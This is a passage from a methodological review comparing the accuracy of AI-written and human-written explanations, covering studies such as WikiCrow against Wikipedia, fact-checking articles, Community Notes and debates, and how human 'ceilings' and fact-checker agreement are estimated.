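| Valid statements | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| Supported, as a share of cited statements | 86.1% | 71.2% |

In the headline figures of 83.0% and 61.5%, a statement fails if its source doesn't support it or if it has no source, and many true statements in an encyclopaedia have no source. Excluding uncited statements raises the figures to 86.1% and 71.2%, which reduces WikiCrow's lead from 21.5 points to 14.9. Almost a third of the lead therefore came from WikiCrow citing sources for nearly everything.

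The remaining lead isn't a difference in false claims either. Skarlinski and colleagues sorted the 65 cited but unsupported statements by cause. In 10 statements from WikiCrow and 16 from Wikipedia, the information was probably right but the citation was in the wrong place or too broad, such as a link to a whole database. They classed 12 WikiCrow statements (7% of its cited statements) and 26 Wikipedia statements (18%) as reasoning errors, where the text contradicted its sources, went further than they did or had no support in any of them. Even a statement classed as a reasoning error may be true, though the cited papers don't establish it. The gap in reasoning errors is large enough to be convincing, but the system's developers did the sorting themselves, so it is weaker evidence than the experts' blind verdicts.

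"Superhuman" is also a strong word for being more accurate than Wikipedia's articles on genes. Volunteers wrote those articles for general readers over many years, and nobody asked a geneticist to write a new one with the same access to papers. The sample included fewer than one statement per article, so it can't show how many articles contained an error.

For another test in the same paper, the researchers recruited nine biologists and other scientists who had PhDs or were working towards one. They had about a week to answer difficult multiple-choice questions about findings in recent papers, could use any online tool, and earned $3 to $12 per question depending on their performance. PaperQA2, the system behind WikiCrow, was right on 85.2% of the questions it answered, compared with 73.8% for the scientists. But it declined to answer 22% of the questions, and it got 66.0% of all questions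 right, about the same as the scientists' 67.7%. Going by the published averages, PaperQA2 gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions and the scientists to about 24%. Whether PaperQA2 beat the scientists or only matched them therefore depends on how skipped questions are scored.

WikiCrow's good citations come from its design, so other AI-written encyclopaedias may not have them. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopaedia, using 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles and 200 pairs on core topics. In both sets, Grokipedia cited fewer sources per 1,000 words than Wikipedia, and a smaller share of its sources were academic or news sources. The comparison covers only the kind and number of sources, so Grokipedia's text could be more or less accurate than Wikipedia's.

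### Specialists as authors and as judges

Asking specialists to write new text gives a stronger human baseline. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten academic specialists each answered one clinical question about headache in 200 to 300 words, with citations, in the style of a review article. They had spent an average of almost 22 years in medicine. Three models answered the same ten questions using a system that searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and summarised the abstracts it found.

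Each specialist then rated all four answers to five questions that other people had written about, without knowing who wrote each answer. For correctness, completeness and conciseness, each answer started with 10 points and lost one for every flaw. The specialists gave usefulness a general rating from 1 to 10.

| | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
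| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

Anthropic's Sonnet scored about the same as the specialists on correctness. Its lower scores for completeness and usefulness could be due to chance, although the difference in usefulness was close to significant (p = 0.057). GPT-4o scored significantly lower than the specialists on all four measures, and Llama 3.1 scored significantly lower on all but correctness.

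Sonnet and the specialists scored equally for correctness but lost points for different kinds of error. Sonnet lost 0.30 points per summary for fabricated content and none for fabricated citations. If the deductions add up to the total, as the scoring rules imply, it lost about 0.58 for misinterpreting the literature, while the specialists lost 0.18 for misinterpretation and the other 0.68 for content or citations that their colleagues considered fabricated. It seems unlikely that experienced doctors made up more than the model did. They may have written things they knew from practice, which a reviewer couldn't find in the literature and marked as invented. Liu and colleagues noticed a similar problem with human summaries of science news. If so, the scoring rules understated the specialists' accuracy, but confirming this would require checking the flagged statements.

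Blinding was only partly successful. Reviewers correctly picked out the human-written summary from the four in 32 of 50 cases (64%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They also chose the specialist's summary as the best in 26 of 50 cases. Some of that preference may come from recognising a colleague's work, since several reviewers mentioned clues such as typing errors in the human text and false statements in the model-written text that a systematic review had been carried out. But reviewers also gave substantive reasons, including better references, drug doses and clinical judgment.

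Although the study collected 200 ratings, its sample was small, with only ten human texts, each by a different person. If one of them had contained five more flaws and all five of its reviewers had noticed, the specialists' average for correctness would have fallen by half a point and Sonnet would have been clearly ahead. The study detected no difference (p = 0.947), but one may still exist. The models also worked from abstracts, while the specialists could draw on full papers and their own experience.

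### When the human text is only a yardstick

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested newer models against a published review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that can bring severe storms to western Europe. They gave the same articles to OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Anthropic's Claude Code (Opus 5) and Google's NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5). Each tool wrote a synthesis on ten themes, such as where the air comes from and what researchers disagree about.

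Two experts rated the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Reviewer A had led the published review, and Reviewer B is an expert on severe storms who had no part in it.

| | Accuracy, Reviewer A | Accuracy, Reviewer B | Insight, Reviewer A | Insight, Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

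Both reviewers scored every tool higher for accuracy than for insight. Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the tools reported the literature largely accurately but didn't synthesise it effectively. That may well be right, but the study doesn't show that the tools scored below people, because the experts didn't rate a human-written synthesis under the same rules. Reviewer A wrote the published review, so could hardly have rated it blind. A student or another meteorologist could have written a synthesis of the same 102 articles, though Reviewer B might have found that uninsightful too.

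The instructions may also have lowered the scores for insight. They required a source and page for every claim, banned outside knowledge and told the tools not to present repeated but unsupported claims as facts. They did not reward well-argued interpretation. Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged the tools to be cautious. The same trade-off between caution and insight makes factual precision a poor measure of a whole explanation.

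The two expert reviewers gave the same rating only 24% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected if each had picked ratings at random. Reviewer A's ratings were 0.94 points higher on average, and the reviewers ranked the tools differently. A human synthesis rated only by Reviewer A would have had an advantage of almost a point over a model's synthesis rated only by Reviewer B, so each reviewer has to rate both human and model syntheses.

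Some of the errors would have been hard to find by checking claims against sources. One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, an error that also appears in several of the articles. In the original definition, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. The tools also exaggerated how far researchers agreed, and one wrote of "absolute consensus". NotebookLM used two direct quotations and cited both incorrectly. It attributed one to an article when the words came from a referee's comment on the manuscript, and it gave the wrong page for the other.

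Access to evidence can greatly affect such a comparison. In an earlier stage of the study, when Codex had to find the articles itself, it found 42 of the 102 without a university library login and 82 with one. Claude Code found 15 without a login and 79 with one. Part of the improvement came from getting past websites that had blocked the tools, so subscriptions may not explain all of it.

### Fact-checks judged by professionals and by readers

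In a blind comparison, professional fact-checkers clearly preferred published articles to model-written ones. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) describes the test, which researchers ran with staff at several fact-checking organisations. The researchers collected 12 claims about climate change that organisations had already checked, and had three systems based on GPT-4o and its smaller version write articles about them. For each claim, the fact-checkers rated the published article and the three generated ones from 1 to 5.

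Human articles averaged 4.83 on fitness to publish. QRAFT, a system the researchers designed to imitate a fact-checker's planning and editing, scored 3.25. Articles produced by a plain request to the smaller model scored 3.16, and those from a system for writing Wikipedia-like articles scored 2.00. Human articles also scored much higher on presenting evidence, at 4.79 compared with 3.62 for the best system. QRAFT beat the human articles only on explaining why the claim was worth checking, by 3.75 to 3.25, and some fact-checking organisations don't require that explanation.

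The fact-checkers' main complaint about QRAFT was that it presented relevant facts without using them to explain the verdict. In one article, it gave the amount of carbon dioxide released by burning fossil fuels but never connected this to the claim being checked, that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is natural. Such an article can be accurate in every sentence and still not explain the verdict. The fact-checkers also noticed that QRAFT presented some statements as general facts when they were true only in a particular context.

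These ratings can't be converted into a false-claim rate, and nobody checked the articles claim by claim. The systems also received the correct verdict and the evidence in advance, so the test covered writing and argument but not research. An organisation had already edited the human-written articles, and a professional may have recognised a published fact-check despite the blinding. These weaknesses could explain part of the 1.6-point gap, but probably not most of it. The models tested are two years out of date, which is a better reason not to apply the result to current ones.

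Lay readers, by contrast, mostly preferred AI-written articles in one study of COVID-19 misinformation. Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, showed 99 people pairs of articles about the same false claim, one from a fact-checking organisation and one by a model (GPT-4, Llama 2 or Mistral 7B). The participants didn't know that AI was involved. About 62% preferred the model's article for clarity, completeness and persuasiveness, and many praised its structure and neutral tone.

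The readers weren't asked to check anything, so the result reflects their impressions of the articles. "Completeness" meant whether an article seemed to provide all the necessary information, which is hard to judge without knowing what it left out. The choice of human articles may also have helped the models. The professional articles averaged 765 words, but Zhou and colleagues used only those with 250 to 400 words, to match the length of the models' articles. This removed length as a clue but also excluded most of the longer investigations.

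All of the claims were false, and the models identified them as false about 94% of the time when they had examples to follow and 91% of the time without them. Some of the model-written articles therefore reached the wrong conclusion, and a reader could have preferred one of those for its clear language.

In these two studies, the fact-checkers and the lay readers read different articles, by different models, and answered different questions, so the results can't show whether fluent text misleads lay readers more than professionals. It plausibly does, given how confident wording affected crowd workers in other experiments. Showing both groups the same pairs, and having a third group check the claims, would settle the question.

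### Notes under posts on X

A much larger comparison took place on the social network X, where volunteers write short, sourced notes under misleading posts and other users rate them. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes an AI system that wrote 1,614 of these Community Notes between November 2025 and January 2026. One model, Grok 4 Fast, searched for evidence, and another, GPT-5 mini, decided whether a note was needed and wrote it. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare the AI notes with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same posts.

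On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically neutral raters rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. The difference was about the same among left-leaning raters but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The difference was also small when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. The ratings were equal in 71% of these cases, while the AI note was rated higher in 16% and the human note in 13%.

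Raters who weren't fully satisfied with a note could tick reasons, including that it was incorrect. On posts with both kinds of note, they chose this reason in 24.0% of such ratings for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI notes' advantage therefore seems to have come from other qualities. Raters were more likely to credit them with good sources (58% compared with 51%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15% compared with 22%). Raters were also more likely to consider the AI notes unnecessary, often because the system had corrected a joke.

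These percentages cover only ratings that were less than fully positive, and a rater who disliked a note's politics may have called it incorrect, so they are not error rates. AI notes had a smaller share of negative ratings than human notes, so the share of all raters who considered them incorrect may also have been lower.

The study wasn't blind, because X labels AI notes, and it is hard to know whether the label made raters stricter or more trusting. The system also skipped about 36% of the posts it retrieved, either because they didn't seem misleading or because it had too little evidence. Human authors may have written good notes on some of those posts. These authors were volunteers, so matching them doesn't imply matching professional fact-checkers.

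### Claims made in an argument

Conversations are harder for human authors, who have to produce claims on the spot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people and models try to change participants' minds about British political issues in text chats. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The models were more persuasive than every human group.

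The researchers measured the accuracy of model and human explanations with the same automated method, which extracted the claims and then checked them with a web search. Some models were more accurate on average than the human groups, and others were far less accurate. A single figure for "AI" would therefore depend mostly on which models the researchers included, which ranged from GPT-4o and Grok 4.20 to Claude Opus 4.6.

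The number of claims differed even more than their accuracy. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the debaters made roughly three, or between four and five after coaching sessions in which they practised against the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that 6% of the debaters' claims and 2% of a model's are false. If errors are independent, the model would make at least one false claim in about 53% of conversations and the debater in about 17%, even though the model's error rate per claim is a third of the debater's.

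Participants' impressions that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person, so an "AI" label can't explain this. But they had no reason to look anything up during a chat, so a judge who checks claims should do better.

The persuaders were trying to change minds, and the human groups earned bonuses for persuasion, not accuracy. Their false claims may be a poor guide to how accurately the same debaters would explain a policy to someone who wanted to understand it. The same applies to the models, which were instructed to persuade by providing information. An AI judge also checked both sides' claims, and it may find it harder to confirm a claim that a debater half remembered and typed in a hurry than one a model stated in full.

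### Which designs go with which results

Models did worst in the comparison where professionals judged finished professional work. They did best against texts that people had written for another purpose, such as Wikipedia's gene articles, or where readers judged the impression an article gave. But the writers, judges, models and questions all differed between studies, so it isn't possible to say which of these made the difference.

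Only the gene and debating studies checked individual statements from both models and people, and in the gene study the experts checked whether citations supported each statement, not whether it was true. The other results come from ratings of whole texts, so a model that scored higher than people may have made more, fewer or just as many false claims.

| Models compared with people | Study | Human authors | Judges | Main design feature behind the result |
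|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below, on fitness to publish | *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* | Professional fact-checkers | Fact-checkers, blind | Edited articles against drafts by older models, which received the verdict and evidence |
| Level for the best model, on correctness | Lozano and colleagues | Headache specialists | Other specialists, partly blind | New texts on the same questions, but only one human text for each |
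| Level, on how often raters called a note incorrect | Li and Bakker | Volunteers on X | Users who saw an AI label | Raters gave opinions, and the system could skip posts |
| Above or below, depending on the model, on accuracy of claims | Hackenburg and colleagues | Lay people, canvassers and debaters | AI judge | Both sides aimed to persuade, and the models made far more claims |
| Above, on support from citations | Skarlinski and colleagues | Wikipedia's volunteers | Experts, blind | Existing articles as the baseline, and missing citations counted as failures |
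| Above, on clarity, completeness and persuasiveness | Zhou and colleagues | Professional fact-checkers | Lay readers, unaware of AI | Short articles only, and no check of accuracy |
| Above, on helpfulness | Li and Bakker | Volunteers on X | Users who saw an AI label | Sources and neutral tone counted as well as accuracy |
| No human score | Al Kalbani and colleagues | None rated | Two experts, blind to the tool | The published review served as a yardstick, not as a competitor |

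## The human ceiling and how it is estimated

In several of these comparisons, models score as well as people or better, so the highest achievable score matters. Researchers use "human ceiling" for two different limits. One is the best accuracy people reach when they write explanations themselves. It depends on who writes, how long they spend and which sources they use, and a model can exceed it. The other, which we call the label ceiling, is the highest score a system that is always right can get on a test whose reference labels contain human errors.

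*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses "ceiling" in an unrelated sense, for tests that models have nearly solved and that therefore no longer separate good models from better ones. This can happen even if every label is correct.

A low label ceiling also makes it hard to measure how accurate people can be, because most of a careful fact-checker's apparent errors may be errors by the judges.

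### What a perfect system scores

Tedeschi and colleagues found a yes-or-no question asking whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage called shower gel an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the reference answer was that it is bad, so anyone who answered according to the passage was marked wrong.

To see how such errors affect scores, let $e$ be the share of true-or-false labels that are wrong, $q$ the system's true accuracy, and $b$ the share of claims on which the system and the label are both wrong. The system and the label are both right on a share $q-e+b$ of the claims. They also match when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. The score is therefore

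$$\text{score} = (q-e+b)+b = q-e+2b$$

A perfect system has $q=1$ and $b=0$, so it scores $1-e$. If 5% of the labels are wrong, it scores 95%. The table shows what other systems would score on 1,000 claims, 50 of them with wrong labels.

| System | Claims it gets wrong | Of these, claims with a wrong label | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| Makes errors unrelated to the labellers' | 30 | about 1.5 | 97% | 92.3% |
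| Shares many of the labellers' mistakes | 30 | 20 | 97% | 96% |
| Makes exactly the labellers' mistakes | 50 | 50 | 95% | 100% |

A system scores higher than one that is always right whenever more than half of its errors fall on claims with wrong labels. A model trained on the same labellers' verdicts could easily do this, and so could a fact-checker who trained alongside them. A human baseline of 98% therefore wouldn't prove that the labels are good. This is harder on a scale with more than two ratings, such as PolitiFact's, because the system has to choose the same wrong rating as the labeller.

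### Estimating the share of wrong labels

Researchers can't see which labels are wrong, so they usually infer the ceiling from how often people disagree.

The easiest way to estimate the ceiling is to score one judge against the others. This tends to put the ceiling too low, because both that judge's mistakes and the others' mistakes lower the score. If all judges are right 90% of the time and err independently, one judge matches another on 82% of claims and matches the majority of three others on about 88%. A perfect system would match that majority on 97%. The human score on the reading test SQuAD1.1 has this flaw. According to Tedeschi and colleagues, the human score on its successor, SQuAD2.0, is based on the majority of about five answers per question, so the two scores aren't comparable.

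A more expensive way to estimate the ceiling is to have two separate panels label the same claims, each with two judges and a referee. If the judges and referees are each right 90% of the time and all errors are independent, 2.8% of a panel's labels are wrong. The two panels then agree on 94.6% of claims, although the label ceiling is 97.2%. If a misleading source also causes both panels to mislabel another 3% of claims, their agreement hardly changes (94.7%), but the ceiling drops to 94.3%. Agreement between panels can therefore underestimate or overestimate the ceiling, and there is no way to tell which from the agreement rate alone.

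Researchers can also recheck only the labels that differ from a model's answers, as Huang and colleagues did with SciFact. The third system in the table, for example, matches the label on 960 of the 1,000 claims. Careful reviewers who recheck the other 40 will find that the label was wrong on 30 and the system on 10. They will conclude that 3% of the labels are wrong and that the system is 99% accurate, when the true figures are 5% and 97%. This method overestimates the ceiling because reviewers never recheck the 20 claims on which the system and the label are both wrong. Reviewers can also underestimate the ceiling if they read the model's reasons first and accept every defensible objection as proof that a label is wrong.

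### Why agreement between people doesn't cap a model's accuracy

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, although many researchers have assumed it can't. If two judges are each right on 80% of true-or-false claims and their errors are independent, they agree with each other on 68%. A perfect model agrees with each judge on 80%, and a model that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, agrees with each on 77%.

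Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, also showed in a large set of simulations that models could beat the agreement between annotators, especially when the annotators were unreliable and applied different standards. According to *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021), researchers tend to mistake human labels for the truth and human agreement for the best possible score because they can observe how often annotators agree, but not how often they are right.

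Beating human agreement doesn't prove that a system is more accurate than humans, though. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) warns that a system that does better than a realistic simulated human may only have learned the errors in one set of labels. It concludes from a case study that a widely used set of labels for detecting controversy could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

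New labels from a second panel with different training and sources would help tell these explanations apart. A model that has picked up the first panel's habits should score lower against the second, while a model that is simply more accurate than the judges should do well against both.

### How often fact-checking organisations agree

Professional fact-checking organisations sometimes check the same claim, which provides data on how often they disagree. The published figures vary widely. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 claims from political advertisements in 2008 and 2012. FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and The Washington Post's Fact Checker agreed on at least 95% of them in every comparison. Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, also found high consistency and used it to defend fact-checking against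 critics who consider its methods unscientific.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) was less reassuring. PolitiFact and the Fact Checker agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the "Half True" or "Mostly False" range. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives a kappa of 0.52. A kappa for ratings on a scale is usually much lower than a raw percentage for broad verdicts, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

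The organisations also choose different claims to check. Lim collected 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 Fact Checker articles on statements by the 2016 presidential candidates, according to Appendix C of the comparison of fact-checkers by Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023). Only 77 statements appeared in both sets, which is 7% of PolitiFact's and 24% of the Fact Checker's. Agreement rates describe only this overlap, and nobody knows whether the organisations would agree as often on the rest.

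Fact-checking organisations that choose different claims to check can also make the same speaker look more or less honest, even if they agree on every claim they share. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reports that 29% of articles by Snopes, a site that checks rumours, rated a claim true or mostly true, compared with 11% at PolitiFact. Researchers who score explanations can avoid this problem by giving all judges the same list of claims.

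### Facts, scales and wording

Lee, Xiong and colleagues used software to look for matching claims in more than 22,000 articles by Snopes and PolitiFact from 2016 to 2022. They found a similar PolitiFact claim for 749 Snopes claims. The two organisations' ratings were identical for 521 of these pairs (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed.

| Reason | Pairs | Example |
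|---|---|---|
| Different rating scales | 98 | Snopes has extra labels, such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire" |
| Different focus | 59 | Both found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" over "False" because their office budgets had grown |
| Different claims | 57 | Snopes rated "five people died" in the Capitol riot true, and PolitiFact rated "only one person died" false |
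| Different dates | 13 | Snopes called a rumour about the rapper DMX's vaccination unproven, and PolitiFact called it false three days later |
| Contradiction | 1 | They disagreed about whom Ben Carson meant by "anyone" in a sentence about voter fraud |

Even the one contradiction between Snopes and PolitiFact was about the meaning of a word. With Snopes's ratings as reference labels, PolitiFact would have scored 70%, or 74% after merging "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False". Treating either figure as the limit of human accuracy would be a serious mistake, because the organisations hardly disagreed about facts.

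One contradiction in 749 pairs probably understates how often the fact-checkers disagree. The researchers manually examined only the pairs with different ratings. The software had matched different claims in 57 of those, so it probably did the same in some of the 521 pairs with the same rating. Most fact-checked claims are false, and two unrelated false claims will often get the same rating. The verdicts also weren't always independent, since PolitiFact's article on DMX cited the one by Snopes.

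Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, looked at 513 statements by Donald Trump as president that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse. The Washington Post's database also contained 77.4% of them, a far larger overlap than Lim found, because the newspaper had tried to catalogue every false or misleading statement Trump made. The two outlets' severity ratings correlated at only 0.45 across the 109 statements that both had rated. Statements that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire" nearly always got the newspaper's harshest ratings, but the ratings for half-truths looked almost random. For instance, the newspaper gave its worst rating to Trump's boast that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it "Half True" because he had received one award for donating land.

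Markowitz and colleagues conclude that the organisations agreed almost completely on whether statements were true or false. Their main comparison could hardly have found disagreement, because it included only statements that both organisations had found at least partly false. In a better test, they searched the newspaper's database for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, and found only one. Absence from the database is weaker evidence of agreement than a "true" rating, but more of the 64 should have appeared there if the two organisations often contradicted each other.

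Agreement still doesn't prove accuracy. *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* (Uscinski, 2015) replied to Amazeen that shared political bias could explain agreement just as well as shared access to the truth. This is a valid objection to using agreement as proof, but it isn't evidence of such bias. Answering it requires a check that doesn't rely on the organisations' articles. Markowitz and colleagues tried this with ten statements that both organisations had found false or misleading. All four researchers independently reached the same verdict on eight. On the other two, three agreed and the fourth leaned the same way but wasn't certain. The result is encouraging, but ten statements are very few, and the four researchers may share a bias too.

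### A crowd of lay people and three fact-checkers

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, had three professional fact-checkers rate the same 207 news articles, so their agreement did not depend on which articles each chose to check. Facebook's software had flagged the articles, often because they seemed likely to be misleading. The fact-checkers spent up to 30 minutes researching each one. All three chose the same category, such as "true" or "misleading", for 49.3% of the articles, and each chose a different category for 8.7%. After the first 20 articles, the researchers discussed the larger disagreements with the fact-checkers and found that they reflected reasoned differences rather than carelessness.

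The fact-checkers also rated accuracy on numerical scales. The average correlation between their ratings was 0.62, and it was lower for political articles (0.56) than for others (0.69). Two of the three fact-checkers agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.81, but the third often gave different ratings. The lowest pairwise correlation was 0.53, and the average implies that the remaining one was about the same.

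The researchers then asked 1,128 lay people to rate articles after reading only the headline and opening. When raters also saw the publisher's name, the average of 22 ratings per article, half from Democrats and half from Republicans, correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. Allen and colleagues report that this was significantly higher than the 0.62 correlation between fact-checkers.

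But the crowd was compared with the average of the three fact-checkers, while the fact-checkers were compared with each other individually. An average is easier to match than one person's ratings because individual errors partly cancel out. If the three fact-checkers' ratings were about equally spread out, the crowd's average correlation with a single fact-checker was about 0.57, slightly below the 0.62 between fact-checkers. That is still close for people who did no research, and a crowd of ten cost around 90 cents per article.

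The 0.62 isn't a ceiling either. Suppose each fact-checker's rating combines a view that all three share with that person's own errors. A rater who tracked the shared view perfectly would then correlate at roughly 0.9 with the average of the three, so a model could score far above both the crowd and any single fact-checker. A second panel of four experienced journalists, who rated the same articles, supports this. Their average correlated at 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average, although individuals within each panel agreed much less with one another.

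The crowd did best on articles where the fact-checkers agreed. Allen and colleagues treated the fact-checkers' most common category as the correct label, then calculated how often the crowd would rate a random true article above a random one that wasn't true. The result was 90–92% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74–78% for the rest. Some of the rest were probably harder to judge, and some probably had poor labels, but either problem would lower the crowd's score.

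### Noise or information

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise assume that each claim has one correct verdict and that judges sometimes miss it. They try to remove the disagreement with clearer instructions, more judges or a referee. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this overlooks real differences between people, since some questions are subjective or have several plausible answers. For such questions, a single label would hide a meaningful split between judges.

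Critics of fact-checking have made a similar argument about politics. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, object to the idea that facts are never ambiguous, and to giving a single rating to a statement that contains several facts. Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact’s Fact-Checks*, examined a random sample of 858 PolitiFact articles. They found that a third gave one rating to several claims, and 11% rated a claim they considered uncheckable, for instance because it was vague or about the future. Even defenders of ratings don't claim that they are very precise. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, described choosing one as "an editorial, not a scientific, method".

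The Security Council claim from Wilde and colleagues is a good test of both positions. Suppose again that 80 of the 193 member states are critical and the rest are silent, and that six of ten fact-checkers call the claim true and four call it false because they disagree about whether to count the silent states.

The fact-checkers split six to four because they read "most" differently. If the researchers added a rule that "most" means more than half of all member states, all ten would answer "false" without having learned anything new about the UN. Treating the split as noise would imply that the majority is probably right and the label should be "true", but a model that answered "false" would then lose a point only for how it read the word.

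Treating the split as information avoids this by recording that 60% of the fact-checkers called the claim true. It also means that a ceiling can exist without any labeling mistakes. If fact-checkers split this way on one claim in ten and agree on the rest, no system can match a randomly chosen fact-checker more than 96% of the time on average. The formula $1-e$ doesn't apply to the claims that divide them, because defining $e$ requires each claim to have a correct label.

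But fact-checkers can also split six to four because some of them were careless. If 120 states had criticised the Council and four of the fact-checkers had missed a joint statement, "true" would be correct on either reading. Recording 60% would present an oversight as a legitimate difference of opinion. Accepting every split also rewards vague writing, since a chatbot that says "many" or "most" without giving a number will rarely be clearly wrong.

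Researchers can find out which kind of disagreement they have by asking the same fact-checkers again a month later. People who made a careless mistake will often change their verdict, while people with a different standard will usually repeat it. Researchers can also replace the vague word with a number, such as "at least 97 member states". If the disagreement disappears, it was about wording. Otherwise, somebody has probably missed or misread evidence, and a referee should settle it.

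If the context makes clear what the author meant by a vague word, it seems best to fix its meaning in advance. Otherwise, it seems best to report the split and leave the claim out of the false-claim rate. People may still disagree about which claims are too vague. When Nieminen and Sankari separately judged whether claims were too vague to rate, their alpha was 0.53. It rose to 0.70 when they combined all the reasons for calling a claim uncheckable, because they had sometimes rejected the same claim for different reasons.

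## How to read a result in which the model falls short

In the running example, 4% of the model's claims and 2% of the human writers' claims are false, and judges mark 7.8% and 6.4% of them false. Researchers would probably report that the model is less accurate than people. To work out what follows from that, it helps to ask seven questions in order:

1. Which people wrote the human texts?
2. Did they do the same task as the model, with the same tools?
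3. What does the score count: false claims, texts with a false claim, or points on a rating scale?
4. How often do the judges err, and is it equally often for both authors?
5. How wide is the interval around the gap?
6. How serious are the mistakes?
7. Which version of the model did the researchers test?

A bad answer to an early question in the list can make the later ones pointless. For instance, if only the human fact-checkers could use a search engine, a precise interval around the accuracy gap is of little use.

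### People, task and unit

The same model answers can look good or bad depending on which people they are compared with. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, a model and three clinical experts answered 50 questions about radiation oncology. The model fell short of the average clinician on 23 questions, of the best clinician on 31, and of all three on 9.

Labels such as "expert" don't guarantee that a human comparison group is more accurate. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" meant one person or several. Local students were right 80.8% of the time. Crowd workers who called themselves experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. A model that scored 75% would be below the students and above both groups of crowd workers.

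A model and the humans it is compared with may not be doing quite the same task, even when they answer the same questions. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* found that physicians answered questions about medicines better than ChatGPT did. The physicians' median answer was 77 words long and ChatGPT's was 186, and the three evaluators recognised nearly all of ChatGPT's answers as AI-written. Some of the shortfall may therefore reflect the evaluators' views on length or on AI.

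The choice between measuring errors per claim and per text matters most when one author makes more claims than the other. With 15 claims per text, the model in the example makes 0.6 false claims per text and the human writers make 0.3. If the model writes 30 claims instead, it makes 1.2 false claims per text, four times as many as the human writers, although its false-claim rate is still double theirs. The longer text also has about 29 true claims compared with 15, so whether it is worse depends on how much the reader needs the additional true claims. With five claims, the model would make 0.2 false claims per text, fewer than the human writers.

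A model can also look worse than people only because it abstains less. Suppose the human writers decline the 20 hardest of 100 questions and the model answers all 100. If 2% of the model's claims are false on the 80 questions that both answered, and 12% on the other 20, its overall rate is 4%. The extra two percentage points come entirely from questions that people declined. Readers may still be better off without those 20 answers, but that depends on what they would do instead. Some scoring rules reward caution directly. In *HalluScore* (2026), annotators record no hallucination whenever a model answers cautiously, so a model could get a perfect score by answering every question that way.

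### The interval around the gap

If the judges err equally often for both authors, dividing the observed gap of 1.4 points by 0.70 corrects it to 2 points, as in the Rogan-Gladen correction. The next step is to estimate how much of that gap could be due to chance.

Say the study has 100 texts per side with 15 claims each. The 1,500 claims per side contain less information than 1,500 unrelated claims would, because errors tend to cluster in the same texts. If each text has $m$ claims, and verdicts on claims from the same text have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the false-claim rate grows by a factor called the design effect. With a correlation of 0.1, this is

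$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+14\times 0.1 = 2.4$$

The 1,500 claims are then worth only 625 independent ones. The standard error of the observed gap is

$$\sqrt{2.4\left(\frac{0.078\times 0.922}{1500}+\frac{0.064\times 0.936}{1500}\right)}\approx 0.0145$$

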